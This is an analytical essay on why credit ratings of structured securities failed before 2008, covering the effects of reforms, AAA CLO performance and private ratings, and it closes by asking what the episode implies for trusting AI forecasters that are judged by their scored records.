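Both models assume that the agency deliberately distorts its opinion. Ratings shopping can happen even when agencies are honest, and Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) show in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* why complex securities make it worse.

Suppose a security is worth 100, and each agency is equally likely to overvalue or undervalue it by the same amount. The issuer asks several agencies and publishes only the highest valuation. With two agencies, the published figure is too low only if both undervalue the security, which happens a quarter of the time. The average errors are:

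| Size of each agency's error | Average bias with two agencies | Average bias with three agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple security) | 0.5 too high | 0.75 too high |
| 10 (complex security) | 5 too high | 7.5 too high |

Every agency in the table is right on average, so the bias comes entirely from the issuer's choice of which ratings to publish. The bias grows when agencies disagree more, as they do about complex securities. For a simple security, the issuer gains little by hiding the lower rating and may do better to publish both, since investors pay more when they are less uncertain. The bias also has an upper limit, because issuers will not buy ratings so unreliable that investors ignore them.

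Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but the bias took thirty years to appear. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the delay to a change in the securities being rated. Investors judged new ratings by how earlier ones had performed, and the earlier ones mostly covered simple debts on which agencies agreed. Even a rational investor would keep trusting the ratings until enough complex securities had matured to reveal the problem.

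A fully informed investor could avoid being misled by treating a missing rating as bad news. If investors always did this, issuers would have to publish every rating. But a missing rating was hard to interpret because, Darcy notes, issuers customarily sought ratings from Moody's and S&P and only occasionally from Fitch, so a missing Fitch rating meant little. Securities with a single rating were also rare, especially among CDO tranches, where the agencies had tended to match each other's grades. Shopping of this kind therefore explains how a trustworthy system can become biased better than it explains the CDO losses.

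### Two reputations at once

These arguments all concern an agency's reputation with investors, who want it to be credible. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, points out that an agency can also have a reputation with issuers, who want it to be lenient.

An agency can have a reputation for leniency among banks and for reliability among investors because banks know more about the mortgages. A bank that assembles a pool of mortgages has a good idea of how risky they are, so if the agency gives a weak pool a high rating, the bank learns at once that the agency is lenient. Investors see only the high rating, which looks the same as one given to a strong pool. They may find out that the pool was weak only years later, or never if the economy stays healthy.

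An agency benefits from a private reputation for leniency only if the same issuers keep coming back. The few banks that issued structured securities returned far more often than ordinary companies did. Frenkel shows that an agency in such a market may deliberately inflate ratings to build a double reputation, for leniency among issuers and for credibility among investors. This would explain why inflation occurred in mortgage securities in particular.

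The theory fits the market's concentration and the contrast with corporate bonds. It fits CLOs less well, since a few banks arranged those too, yet their AAA tranches did not default. A private reputation for leniency causes harm only when the underlying assets are bad enough for leniency to matter.

Some economists still think reputation works. In Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, although issuers can still hide ratings they dislike. The two economists instead blame regulators' reliance on ratings.

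### Ratings as regulatory licences

In 1999 the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that ratings could be valuable even if they were inaccurate, because so many rules referred to them. Jeon and Lovo trace these rules back to 1930, when the Federal Reserve began using ratings to judge the risk of banks' bond holdings. In 1936 another US regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, allowed national banks to buy only bonds that at least two rating manuals classed as investment grade. From 1975, the SEC let brokers set aside less capital against highly rated securities, and in the early 1980s it limited money market funds to securities with high ratings from at least two recognized agencies. Insurance regulators and the international Basel II rules for banks also adopted ratings.

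In Partnoy's view, a rating agency sells a regulatory licence. Suppose the rules require a bank to fund $8 of every $100 of BBB securities with its own capital, but only $1.60 of every $100 of AAA securities. If capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the AAA label saves it 10% of $6.40, or 64 cents a year, on each $100. The bank would save this even if it knew the security was no safer than BBB. It might therefore prefer an inflated rating to an accurate one, since it could then hold a risky, high-yielding asset with little capital.

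An agency that investors no longer believe can still sell licences as long as regulators recognize its ratings, which removes much of the penalty that the reputation argument relies on. Jeon and Lovo observe that the large agencies stayed very powerful after the crisis destroyed much of their reputation, as Partnoy's theory would predict.

Kisgen and Strahan studied a natural experiment that began in 2003, when the SEC added the Canadian agency DBRS to its list of recognized agencies. This didn't change the bonds DBRS rated, and presumably didn't make its analysts more skilful. Yet its ratings now affected the yields on those bonds, most strongly around the boundary between investment grade and junk, where most of the rules that use ratings apply. Official status therefore has a value separate from the quality of an agency's analysis.

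Ratings can still contain information. Corporate ratings carried the same legal privileges for decades and still ranked companies well. Competition between licensed agencies doesn't always lower standards either. When S&P began rating insurance companies, a market A. M. Best had dominated, it applied stricter standards than A. M. Best. Jeon and Lovo conclude that the reputation view and the licence view are both partly true, which seems right. Regulation by itself did not make ratings wrong, but it created a large group of buyers who needed ratings and had little reason to check them.

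### What the shared scale encouraged

Many private investors had also written ratings into their own rules. Every investor the Committee on the Global Financial System spoke to seemed to use ratings to limit what fund managers could buy. This is a reasonable way for pension fund trustees, for example, to control a manager they cannot watch every day. But a rule such as "AA or better" treats a company's bond and a CDO tranche as interchangeable.

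The agencies encouraged investors to treat AAA structured debt as equivalent to AAA corporate debt. Moody's stated that it calibrated its structured ratings to its corporate scale. S&P wrote in 2007 that an AAA corporate bond "should exhibit the same degree of credit quality" as an AAA securitized one. Darcy suggests that the past performance of highly rated debt had created a popular belief that AAA debt essentially never fails. An investor could combine the clean corporate record with the agencies' claim of equivalence and conclude that AAA tranches were just as safe. The logic was sound, but the claim of equivalence was a statement of intent that nobody had tested through a national housing slump.

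The shared scale also helped investors explain away a warning sign. AAA structured securities paid more than corporate or government bonds with the same rating, which a sceptic might have taken as evidence of extra risk. According to the committee, many long-term investors may instead have seen the extra yield as a reward for holding something hard to sell. That explanation appealed to pension funds and insurers that did not plan to sell, because it made the extra income look almost free. But investors could rule out credit risk only by relying on the rating, so they were using the rating to interpret the one piece of independent evidence that might have contradicted it.

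### How the careful buyers lost their influence

Some buyers of subprime securities had checked the loans. Until 1997, specialist insurance companies guaranteed most subprime RMBS. Insurers could refuse to cover loans they thought were too risky, and the committee considered their willingness to do so an important check on lenders. From 1997 to 2003, about half of the deals used this insurance, and the rest relied on junior tranches, which issuers aimed at experienced property investors.

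From 2004, CDOs took over as the main buyers. If a property investor wanted a yield 3 percentage points above a safe bond for a BBB subprime tranche, and a CDO would accept 2, the seller chose the CDO. CDOs could outbid the insurers and property investors because most of the securities they issued against those tranches got AAA ratings and so paid little interest. CDO managers examined lenders less closely than the earlier buyers had and accepted loans that those buyers would have rejected. The analysts Mark Adelson and David Jacob argued in 2008 that the CDOs' takeover was the event that fundamentally changed the market.

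Cautious investors can discipline a market only if they have enough money to affect prices. Once CDO managers were willing to buy almost every BBB tranche, lenders could get funding even when careful investors refused to buy.

Expertise did not fully protect the investors who remained. The committee thought it unlikely that the sophisticated banks and insurers that held the super-senior tranches of CDOs had relied on the ratings of those tranches. But although they did their own checks on the tranches, they seem to have relied on the agencies' ratings of the RMBS inside the CDOs, and so on the agencies' assessment of the underlying loans.

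All the investment managers the committee interviewed said ratings helped them narrow their options but did not determine what they bought. Some investors said they then tested the cash flows and read the legal documents closely. The committee warned that its sample was small and that anyone who had relied entirely on ratings was unlikely to admit it.

### What could a careful user have known?

In January 2005, the committee published *The role of ratings in structured finance*, which warned that tranching could give a security a different pattern of risk from a bond with the same rating, so the rating alone could not fully describe that risk. It also discussed how the downgrade of a large bond insurer might affect the financial system. The agencies downgraded several in late 2007 and early 2008. In May 2005, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that CDO tranches challenged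 even the most sophisticated investors, and advised them "not to rely solely on rating-agency assessments of credit risk". Skreta and Veldkamp quote his remarks and also cite a 2007 study by Joseph Mason and Joshua Rosner, which found that CDOs had defaulted significantly more often than corporate bonds with identical ratings.

Investors could learn from these warnings that the same letter rating could mean different things, but not that AAA tranches would collapse, or which ones would. The 2005 report covered structured finance in general, so an investor who avoided all tranched securities because of it would also have missed the CLOs that repaid in full. Respectable opinion on house prices was also reassuring. Research from 2004 and 2005 attributed much of the boom to low interest rates and better-quality homes, and the United States had not had a nationwide fall in prices since the 1930s.

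Market prices later gave a sharper signal. The ABX indexes, launched in January 2006, provided the first widely quoted prices for subprime risk. Each index tracked securities of one rating from 20 large deals. The BBB- indexes for recent loans fell steeply in January and February 2007, months before the agencies' mass downgrades in July. The AAA indexes stayed close to full value until that summer.

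The safety of an AAA tranche of an ABS CDO depended on the BBB tranches that the CDO owned, and their prices were already falling. Anyone who knew what the CDO contained could have seen this, but an investor who checked the AAA index rather than the BBB index might have been wrongly reassured. The falling prices were not conclusive, because the indexes covered few deals and a small number of traders could move them, but they were a strong reason to ask questions. Fitch's admission in March 2007 that its model depended on rising house prices was another.

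In *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009), Manuel Adelino tested whether investors had information about risk beyond the ratings by comparing mortgage securities' initial yields with their later performance. Among securities rated below AAA, those with higher initial yields later suffered more downgrades and defaults than others with the same rating, so buyers had spotted some differences that the agencies missed. Among AAA securities, initial yields did not predict later performance.

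Buyers of lower tranches had more reason to investigate because they would lose money first. Buyers of AAA tranches had paid for safety, partly to avoid having to investigate. Initial prices therefore carried the least information for AAA tranches, which made up almost nine tenths of the mortgage securities by value.

He, Qian and Strahan found higher yields on AAA tranches from large issuers, which suggests that AAA buyers had not ignored risk entirely. They may have distrusted large issuers in general without being able to identify the bad deals. Judging individual deals would have meant studying the lenders behind them. The first big wave of downgrades, in July 2007, fell mainly on securities from four firms, which suggests that lenders differed in important ways. But a fund with a small holding in each of many deals could not easily justify the cost of looking for those differences.

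How much blame investors deserve therefore depends on when they bought. In 2005, careful buyers could have known that the agencies' record on corporate bonds did not cover these securities, and that official bodies advised against relying on the rating alone. That was enough to justify holding less or demanding a higher yield, though not to predict a collapse. By March 2007, they could also see that the market had marked down the tranches inside the newest CDOs. Investors nevertheless continued to buy ABS CDOs from banks that year.

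## Have the reforms made rating records more trustworthy?

Congress passed its first law on rating agencies in 2006, when some of the worst mortgage securities were already on sale. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that until then, the SEC had never defined a nationally recognized agency or specified how a firm could become one. The 2006 law set up a registration system, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added much stricter rules. The European Union passed its own regulation in 2009. Investors can now check an agency's past performance far more easily than they could in 2006, but they still have to decide what to buy years before the results arrive.

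### Statistics in a common format

Every agency registered in the United States must publish standard performance statistics each year. For each class of security, the agency takes the ratings it had outstanding one, three and ten years earlier. It then reports what share of each grade moved to another grade, defaulted, or dropped out because the issuer repaid the debt or the agency withdrew the rating.

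The common format stops agencies from choosing whichever method makes their record look best. It also shows withdrawn ratings separately, so companies that lose their ratings are no longer counted among those that did not default.

These statistics would have done little to expose the problem in 2006. A buyer that summer could have seen three-year results for ratings outstanding at the end of 2002, and house prices rose over those three years. AAA mortgage securities issued before 2003 lost almost nothing even in the crash, so the results would have looked excellent. The categories are also broad, so prime and subprime mortgage securities would have appeared in the same table.

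A subprime security issued in June 2006 would have entered the statistics at the end of that year. Agencies have 90 days after each year ends to file their figures, so its results would have appeared on this schedule:

| Horizon | Results cover the period to | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| One year | December 2007 | March 2008 |
| Three years | December 2009 | March 2010 |
| Ten years | December 2016 | March 2017 |

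Even the one-year results would have come eight months after the first mass downgrades.

The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's market regulator, runs a public database called CEREP. Agencies submit their rating data in a common format, which the database uses to calculate default and transition rates. This gives agencies less control over how their records are presented, but it still takes just as long to see how the ratings perform.

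US agencies must also publish the histories of individual ratings, which let outsiders recalculate the results. But SEC (2025), a staff report on the regulator's examinations, found that one small agency had left out many ratings for two months in a row. The staff had found incomplete histories at one of the large agencies a year earlier and was still checking whether that agency's new procedures worked.

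### Disclosing what a rating depends on

Investors in 2006 would have learned more from the agencies' assumptions than from their past results. In 2008 the Committee on the Global Financial System recommended that agencies show how each structured rating would change under different assumptions about default rates, recoveries and correlations. It also wanted them to disclose when they had limited data on the assets, and to consider whether rapid growth in similar products had undermined their methods. The agencies responded, correctly, that structural breaks limit the usefulness of historical data, but this applies equally to the records they had used to win investors' trust.

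US rules now require a disclosure form with each rating. The form must describe the data the agency used, assess their quality, and show how sensitive the rating is to the agency's assumptions. Buyers could have seen the risk before any mortgage defaulted if such a form had shown that an AAA tranche of an ABS CDO would fall to junk at a somewhat higher assumed correlation.

The value of such a form depends on which assumptions the agency varies. An agency that expected flat house prices might have tested a 5% fall and reported that its ratings were safe. SEC staff also found forms at one agency that contradicted themselves, named the wrong company or gave the wrong rating.

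### The "(sf)" suffix

The committee also wanted agencies to distinguish structured ratings more clearly from corporate ones. Some investors and agencies objected that a separate scale would be expensive and confusing. In May 2008, S&P asked market participants whether it should add an identifier to its existing letter ratings instead. The European regulation later required an additional symbol, and the large agencies adopted "(sf)", as in AAA(sf).

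Buyers can tell from the suffix that the risk may differ from a company's, but not by how much or in which direction. The AAA subprime RMBS that largely held up and the AAA tranches of ABS CDOs that collapsed would have carried the same suffix. An investment rule can also require "AAA" regardless of the suffix.

### Rules against conflicts of interest

Issuers still pay for most ratings, but US rules now limit how far a client can influence an agency. One rule bars employees who take part in sales from helping to determine ratings. The SEC staff recently found a senior employee at one agency doing both. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence ratings but issued a warning letter. A small agency had judged its analysts partly on how quickly they produced ratings, and the staff thought this system also served sales goals. The agency has since dropped it.

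Another rule prohibits an agency from rating securities for a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. It would probably not have affected the large agencies in 2006. Even a bank that supplied a fifth of Moody's structured-finance business would have provided only about 9% of the agency's total revenue, so it could have put heavy pressure on Moody's while staying under the limit.

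The 10% limit affects small agencies much more. Egan-Jones, the agency paid mainly by investors, asked for a temporary exemption after a client requested an unusually large number of ratings in November 2025. The SEC refused in March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports. Egan-Jones (2026) complained that a small firm naturally depends more on each client. That is true, but this dependence also makes the conflict of interest more serious.

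In 2010 Congress considered a more radical solution, an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have chosen the agency that gave each structured security its first rating. Agencies could then not have won future deals by rating leniently, and banks could not have shopped for the best rating. The main difficulty was how the board should choose. Rewarding accuracy would have meant waiting years for results, while assigning work at random would have given careless agencies as much of it as careful ones.

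Congress asked the SEC to study the idea instead. The staff's report on assigned ratings is dated December 2012 (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*), and the SEC never adopted the plan. Assignment would have addressed the payment problem more directly than any rule that passed. But it would not have corrected the agencies' models, which probably accounted for more of the CDO losses than the payment problem did.

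### What happened when lawsuits became easier

Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue rating agencies by removing their exemption from the liability that other experts face when a company quotes them in a prospectus. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the prospectuses of many asset-backed securities, so issuers could not sell new ones to the public. The SEC staff waived the requirement within days and later made the waiver indefinite, so the threat of liability had little effect in the market where the worst failures had occurred.

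In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found no evidence that the law had improved corporate ratings. After it passed, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for companies that did not default soon afterwards. Their downgrades also gave investors less information. These effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, so Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

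An agency that faces punishment for missed defaults can protect itself by lowering all its ratings. If it moves 100 companies from BBB to BB and two of them default, it has avoided two missed defaults but issued 98 false warnings, and it is no better at identifying which companies will default. The study shows that an agency can become more cautious without becoming more accurate. It covers corporate bonds, which were not the main problem before the crisis, so it doesn't show that the law failed in structured finance.

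Evidence from commercial mortgages is also discouraging. Dodd-Frank was already law when S&P eased its standards to regain business, the episode that Baghai and Becker studied. *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?* (Griffin and Nickerson, 2023) dates the higher ratings to 2012 and cites research by Flynn and Ghent, who found that agencies entering the same market between 2009 and 2014 had catered to issuers. In January 2015, S&P settled SEC charges over its commercial-mortgage ratings and agreed not to rate one major type of new deal for a year. Regulators were therefore more willing to punish an agency than they had been before the crisis, but the law had not removed the temptation to win business by easing standards.

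### Who still relies on the large agencies?

Dodd-Frank required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, which should have made official recognition less valuable. Private rules have been slower to change. The SEC staff notes that investment guidelines commonly require ratings from particular agencies, and that many have named Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Some bond indexes also include only securities rated by specified agencies. Index funds grew from 21% of the assets in long-term US funds in 2011 to 43% in 2021, so index rules now matter more.

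The three large agencies held 98.8% of all outstanding ratings in 2007 and still held 94.15% at the end of 2023. Their share of asset-backed ratings fell much further, from 91% in Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012) to 67.24% at the end of 2023. Part of that drop occurred because DBRS had just moved many ratings from its government category to its asset-backed one.

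The SEC staff also measured the share of each new market that each agency rated in the first half of 2024. The shares add up to more than 100% because most deals have several ratings.

| Agency | CLOs | Mortgage-backed securities, excluding commercial | Conduit commercial mortgages (pools of loans to many borrowers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 54.4% | 14.8% | 49.5% |
| Moody's | 47.5% | 12.9% | 50.5% |
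| Fitch | 41.0% | 62.6% | 100.0% |
| KBRA | 0.7% | 42.5% | 89.6% |
| DBRS | 0% | 46.0% | 10.4% |

New competitors have won business rating mortgage securities, but very little rating CLOs. More competition doesn't guarantee better ratings, as the commercial-mortgage studies show. It also creates a problem for anyone who relies on default records, because newer agencies have shorter ones. KBRA assigned its first rating in July 2011, after the crash. Its default study for 2011 to 2025 found very few defaults among RMBS and none in structured credit, the category that includes CLOs. These good results come from years without a national housing slump, as did the mortgage data the agencies had in 2006.

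### Are AAA CLO tranches safe or lucky?

CLOs are the best current test of structured ratings, since the agencies still rate them much as they did before the crisis. S&P Global (2021) says it still uses CDO Evaluator and a separate cash-flow model, and that a committee considers the results alongside qualitative factors.

Griffin and Nickerson studied how the agencies rated CLOs during the pandemic, using 1,185 CLOs with $591 billion of debt issued between 2014 and 2019. Between March and August 2020, S&P and Moody's downgraded about a quarter of the loans in these pools. The researchers' simulations, based on S&P's methods, implied that about 27% of the tranches should also have been downgraded. By August, S&P had downgraded only 2.0% of tranches by value and Moody's 1.75%.

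Neither agency downgraded any AAA tranches, although Moody's own guidance implied that 9.2% of them should have been downgraded. For 394 of the CLOs, monthly reports also showed whether the AAA tranches could withstand the defaults in S&P's AAA scenario. In June 2020, the AAA tranches of 12.5% of these CLOs failed this test. By August, 8% still failed.

Two of the innocent explanations for the gap do not fit the data. The correlation between loan prices rose in every CLO, which suggests that the senior tranches were not protected by loans becoming less likely to default together. The CLOs had not built up extra protection before the pandemic either, since the cushions beneath their senior tranches had not grown and their pools had generally become riskier.

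CLO managers made their pools look safer by replacing risky loans and buying loans with shorter maturities. Without these changes, the failure rate in August would have been 18.8% instead of 8%. Selling risky loans can reduce a pool's risk, though the manager may have to sell them at a loss. Shortening maturities is less convincing because the risk returns when the manager reinvests. On S&P's corporate averages, a B-rated company has a 15.6% chance of default over five years and a 2.9% chance over one year. If a manager swaps a five-year loan for a one-year loan and then buys a new B-rated loan every year, the chance of at least one default over five years is still about 13.8%. Nickerson and Griffin compare this to window-dressing.

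Griffin and Nickerson conclude that the agencies must also have made qualitative adjustments, but they could not determine why. The agencies may have expected the Federal Reserve to support the market, or feared that downgrades would force insurers and pension funds to sell. They also had a commercial reason not to weaken demand for new CLOs.

European CLOs followed a similar pattern. By the end of September 2020, S&P had resolved warnings about possible downgrades on 25 tranches, according to S&P Global's *European CLO Performance Index Report Q2 2020* (2020). It had downgraded 18 of those tranches, all rated BBB or lower.

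Yet no AAA CLO tranche has lost principal, in 2020 or before. The case for sound structure starts with the size of the cushion. In Griffin and Nickerson's sample, the AAA tranches equalled about 63% of the value of the loans, so losses had to reach about 37% before AAA investors lost anything. How many loans must default to cause such losses depends on how much lenders recover:

| Share recovered from defaulted loans | Share of loans that must default before AAA loses principal |
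|---|---|
| 60% | 93% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 30% | 53% |

Even among companies that S&P rates CCC or lower, only about half have defaulted within ten years. CLOs also have rules, which the table ignores, that divert cash from junior investors to senior ones when a pool deteriorates. LSTA (2020) cited a Moody's stress test to argue that AAA losses would require extraordinary and prolonged defaults. The LSTA is a trade association for the corporate loan market and has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

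AAA CLOs may have survived by luck, because the record contains only two severe crises and governments intervened in both. Even if each crisis had a one-in-three chance of breaking them, they would have had a 44% chance of surviving both. If a severe recession comes once a decade, AAA tranches must survive it more than 99.8% of the time to meet the ten-year standard in Fitch's table, and two recessions are too few to show that they do.

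Sound structure seems to better explain why these tranches have survived. A CLO owns loans rather than the thin tranches that caused ABS CDOs to fail, and the cushion beneath its AAA tranches is larger than before the crisis, when AAA tranches made up about 70% of a typical CLO. But the evidence shows only that the tranches are very safe, not that their default rate is as low as AAA implies. The failed model tests suggest that at least some did not meet S&P's own standard for AAA in 2020.

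### Private ratings and the cases of 2025 and 2026

Many ratings are now harder to check than mortgage ratings were in 2006. An agency gives a *private letter rating* only to the issuer and a limited number of investors, who agree not to circulate it widely. The Structured Finance Association, an industry group, explains in *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) that US insurers use these ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against an investment. State regulators oversee insurers, so Dodd-Frank's order to federal regulators did not end this use.

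The number of privately rated securities held by US insurers rose from 2,850 in 2019 to 8,152 in 2023, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' organization. The securities were worth about $350 billion. In the original version of the association's study, small agencies rated them about three notches higher on average than the association's own analysts did, and large agencies about two notches higher.

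Three notches would raise a company from BB to BBB, and BB companies have defaulted about four times as often over five years as BBB companies. The higher rating would also let an insurer hold less capital. The study compares one set of forecasts with another, so it doesn't prove that the agencies are wrong. Too few of the investments have matured to show whose forecasts are better, and the association's analysts may be too strict. KBRA objected to the findings.

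Agencies must disclose the reasoning behind a private rating only to the people who can see the rating, so the public disclosure reforms do not help anyone else. Private ratings are common in some markets. KBRA has given them to about 22% of the asset-backed deals and 56% of the structured credit deals it has rated since 2011. KBRA does at least include unpublished ratings in its study of rating changes.

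Private ratings also complicate the argument, which Egan-Jones still makes, that investors paying for ratings reduces conflicts of interest. An insurer that wants to hold less capital may prefer a lenient agency even when it pays for the rating and bears the losses.

In October 2025 Egan-Jones applied to resume official ratings of asset-backed and government securities, which the SEC had barred it from issuing more than a decade earlier. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the firm had enough money and management to produce ratings with integrity (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). The SEC rejected the application on 12 August because the firm had given inaccurate information about its work on asset-backed securities, according to Corso's *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (2026).

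In a separate statement about its application, Egan-Jones (2026) argued that the established agencies had "missed the mark" again with Tricolor, which made car loans to people with poor credit, and First Brands, which made car parts. Both companies went bankrupt in September 2025. Egan-Jones competes with the agencies it criticized, and it did not say in the statement which ratings had failed or how much investors lost. Smaller agencies also rate securities backed by subprime car loans. DBRS alone rated about a quarter of new deals in the first half of 2024.

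Tricolor also faced allegations of pledging the same loans to more than one lender. A good default record and a sound model offer little protection if an agency rates a pool using false loan data, so the agency has to check the data. In 2022 the SEC staff found that one small agency did not appear to gather and analyze all the important facts before rating a deal. By the end of the 2024 examinations, it still had not fixed the problem.

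## What does the case imply for trusting AI advisers with scored records?

The rating agencies had a good record on one kind of debt, and many investors came to trust their ratings on another kind because it carried the same letter grades. People who take advice from AI systems could make the same mistake. AI systems now assign probabilities to future events, and several organizations score these forecasts. One simple proposal is to publish an AI system's forecasts, score them as the outcomes become known, and rely on its advice as far as the scores warrant.

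The proposal has considerable merit because a public score gives users evidence they can check, instead of a developer's claims about its own product. Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting website, launched its FutureEval benchmark partly to find out when AI forecasting becomes "something we can actually rely on". Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, asks in *Not So Fast* for an open dashboard that would track the most accurate forecasters, human or AI, on questions that decision-makers choose. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already shows forecasts from three AI companies beside those of experts, along with the reasoning and the outcomes so far.

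Writers on AI governance have drawn lessons from finance mainly about the outsiders who inspect AI systems. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) cites several works on credit rating agencies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of repeating what happened in financial auditing before 2008. Extending the comparison to AI systems that make forecasts is an inference, as are the tests the ratings case suggests for them.

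### What the scores show so far

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark consisting only of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In 2024 the best AI systems did worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026 several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' scores, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

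The institute cautions that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, which is not how they normally work. This objection is sound, though the company has a commercial interest in making it.

ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market's probability for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with that probability. By August 2026, 442 of them had done significantly worse than they would have by copying it. After a correction for the number of tests, none had demonstrably done better, although the top AI system and the superforecasters came close.

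Metaculus runs a separate contest between AI systems and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, it scored 297 questions on events due between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their answers from the AI systems. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the team of the ten best AI systems scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant.

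Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, likened recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

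AI systems are about as good as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Competent ones haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously on questions that take years to resolve.

### A question without precedent

Suppose an AI adviser has forecast 10,000 events, with each outcome known within months. It gave 1,000 of those events a 2% chance, and 20 of them happened, so its 2% forecasts were well calibrated. An electricity company now wants to be the first to let a new kind of AI system run its grid without human approval. The company asks the adviser how likely the system is to cause a major blackout within five years, and the adviser answers 2%.

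In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blogger asked one company's AI forecaster how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. A 7% forecast for 2040 looks the same as a 7% forecast for next month, much as an AAA rating looked the same on a tranche as on a company.

The number of questions in a record is a poor guide to whether the record covers the kind of question now being asked. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a ForecastBench set of 6,402 questions, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes benchmarks for including questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings.

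Even if a few unprecedented questions are in the record, the average will hide how badly the adviser does on them. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 events were unprecedented, and that their true chance was 20% instead of 2%:

| Kind of event | Number | True chance | Expected to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990 | 2% | 19.8 |
| Unprecedented | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 21.8 |

A perfectly calibrated adviser would expect a total of 20. Chance alone would often move the total by four or five, so nobody could detect a tenfold error on the most important questions.

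A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating well between likely and unlikely outcomes. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but rely only on the *base rate*, the frequency of such events. The first deployment of a new kind of system has no base rate to rely on.

Common scoring rules also give little credit for foreseeing rare events. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events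 but is somewhat better at the coin flips scores about 0.10 and ranks higher, even though a company worried about a rare event such as a blackout should prefer the first forecaster.

The adviser's record may also depend on market prices, which are unlikely to exist for a blackout caused by a system that nobody has used yet. ForecastBench runs its own simple AI models on the same questions with and without the market's probability. Dominus found that they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect foresight and always answering 50% earns 50. These models lack access to news, so the best systems probably depend on the market less. In the Metaculus contest, AI systems came close to the professionals without seeing their answers.

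#### Has the record been through a change of regime?

Thousands of forecasts can depend on a few large events, as thousands of corporate ratings depended on a few recessions. For example, Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election.

Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on one election, in which two candidates are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster gives each answer a 50% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Two other forecasters each answer as if a different candidate were certain to win. One gets a perfect score of 0 and ranks first, while the other gets 1 and ranks last. Their strategy scores 0.5 on average, twice the honest forecaster's score, but one of them always beats the honest forecaster. Anyone who picks the adviser with the best record may therefore be picking one who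 gambled and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the result.

The electricity company's question also concerns AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Its example is the 5% chance they gave that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems) in 2026. Some experts think these underestimates are a single correlated error that will not necessarily continue. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates, which works well elsewhere, works badly for AI.

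#### Do people adapt to the score?

Once mortgage lenders could sell loans on the strength of a credit score, the same score no longer indicated the same risk of default. The electricity company could exploit the adviser in a similar way, by rewording its plan until it gets the number it wants. If each version of the plan is independently as likely to produce an answer of 2% as 6%, five versions give a 97% chance of at least one 2%. According to the Hindustan Times article, using one company's system costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes, so five attempts are cheap. A regulator could guard against this by asking for a log of every question the company put to the adviser.

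#### Who pays, and who picks the adviser?

One founder says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts. They lose money when forecasts are wrong, so they have good reason to want accurate ones. The electricity company needs to persuade its board, insurer and regulator, so it may prefer a low number.

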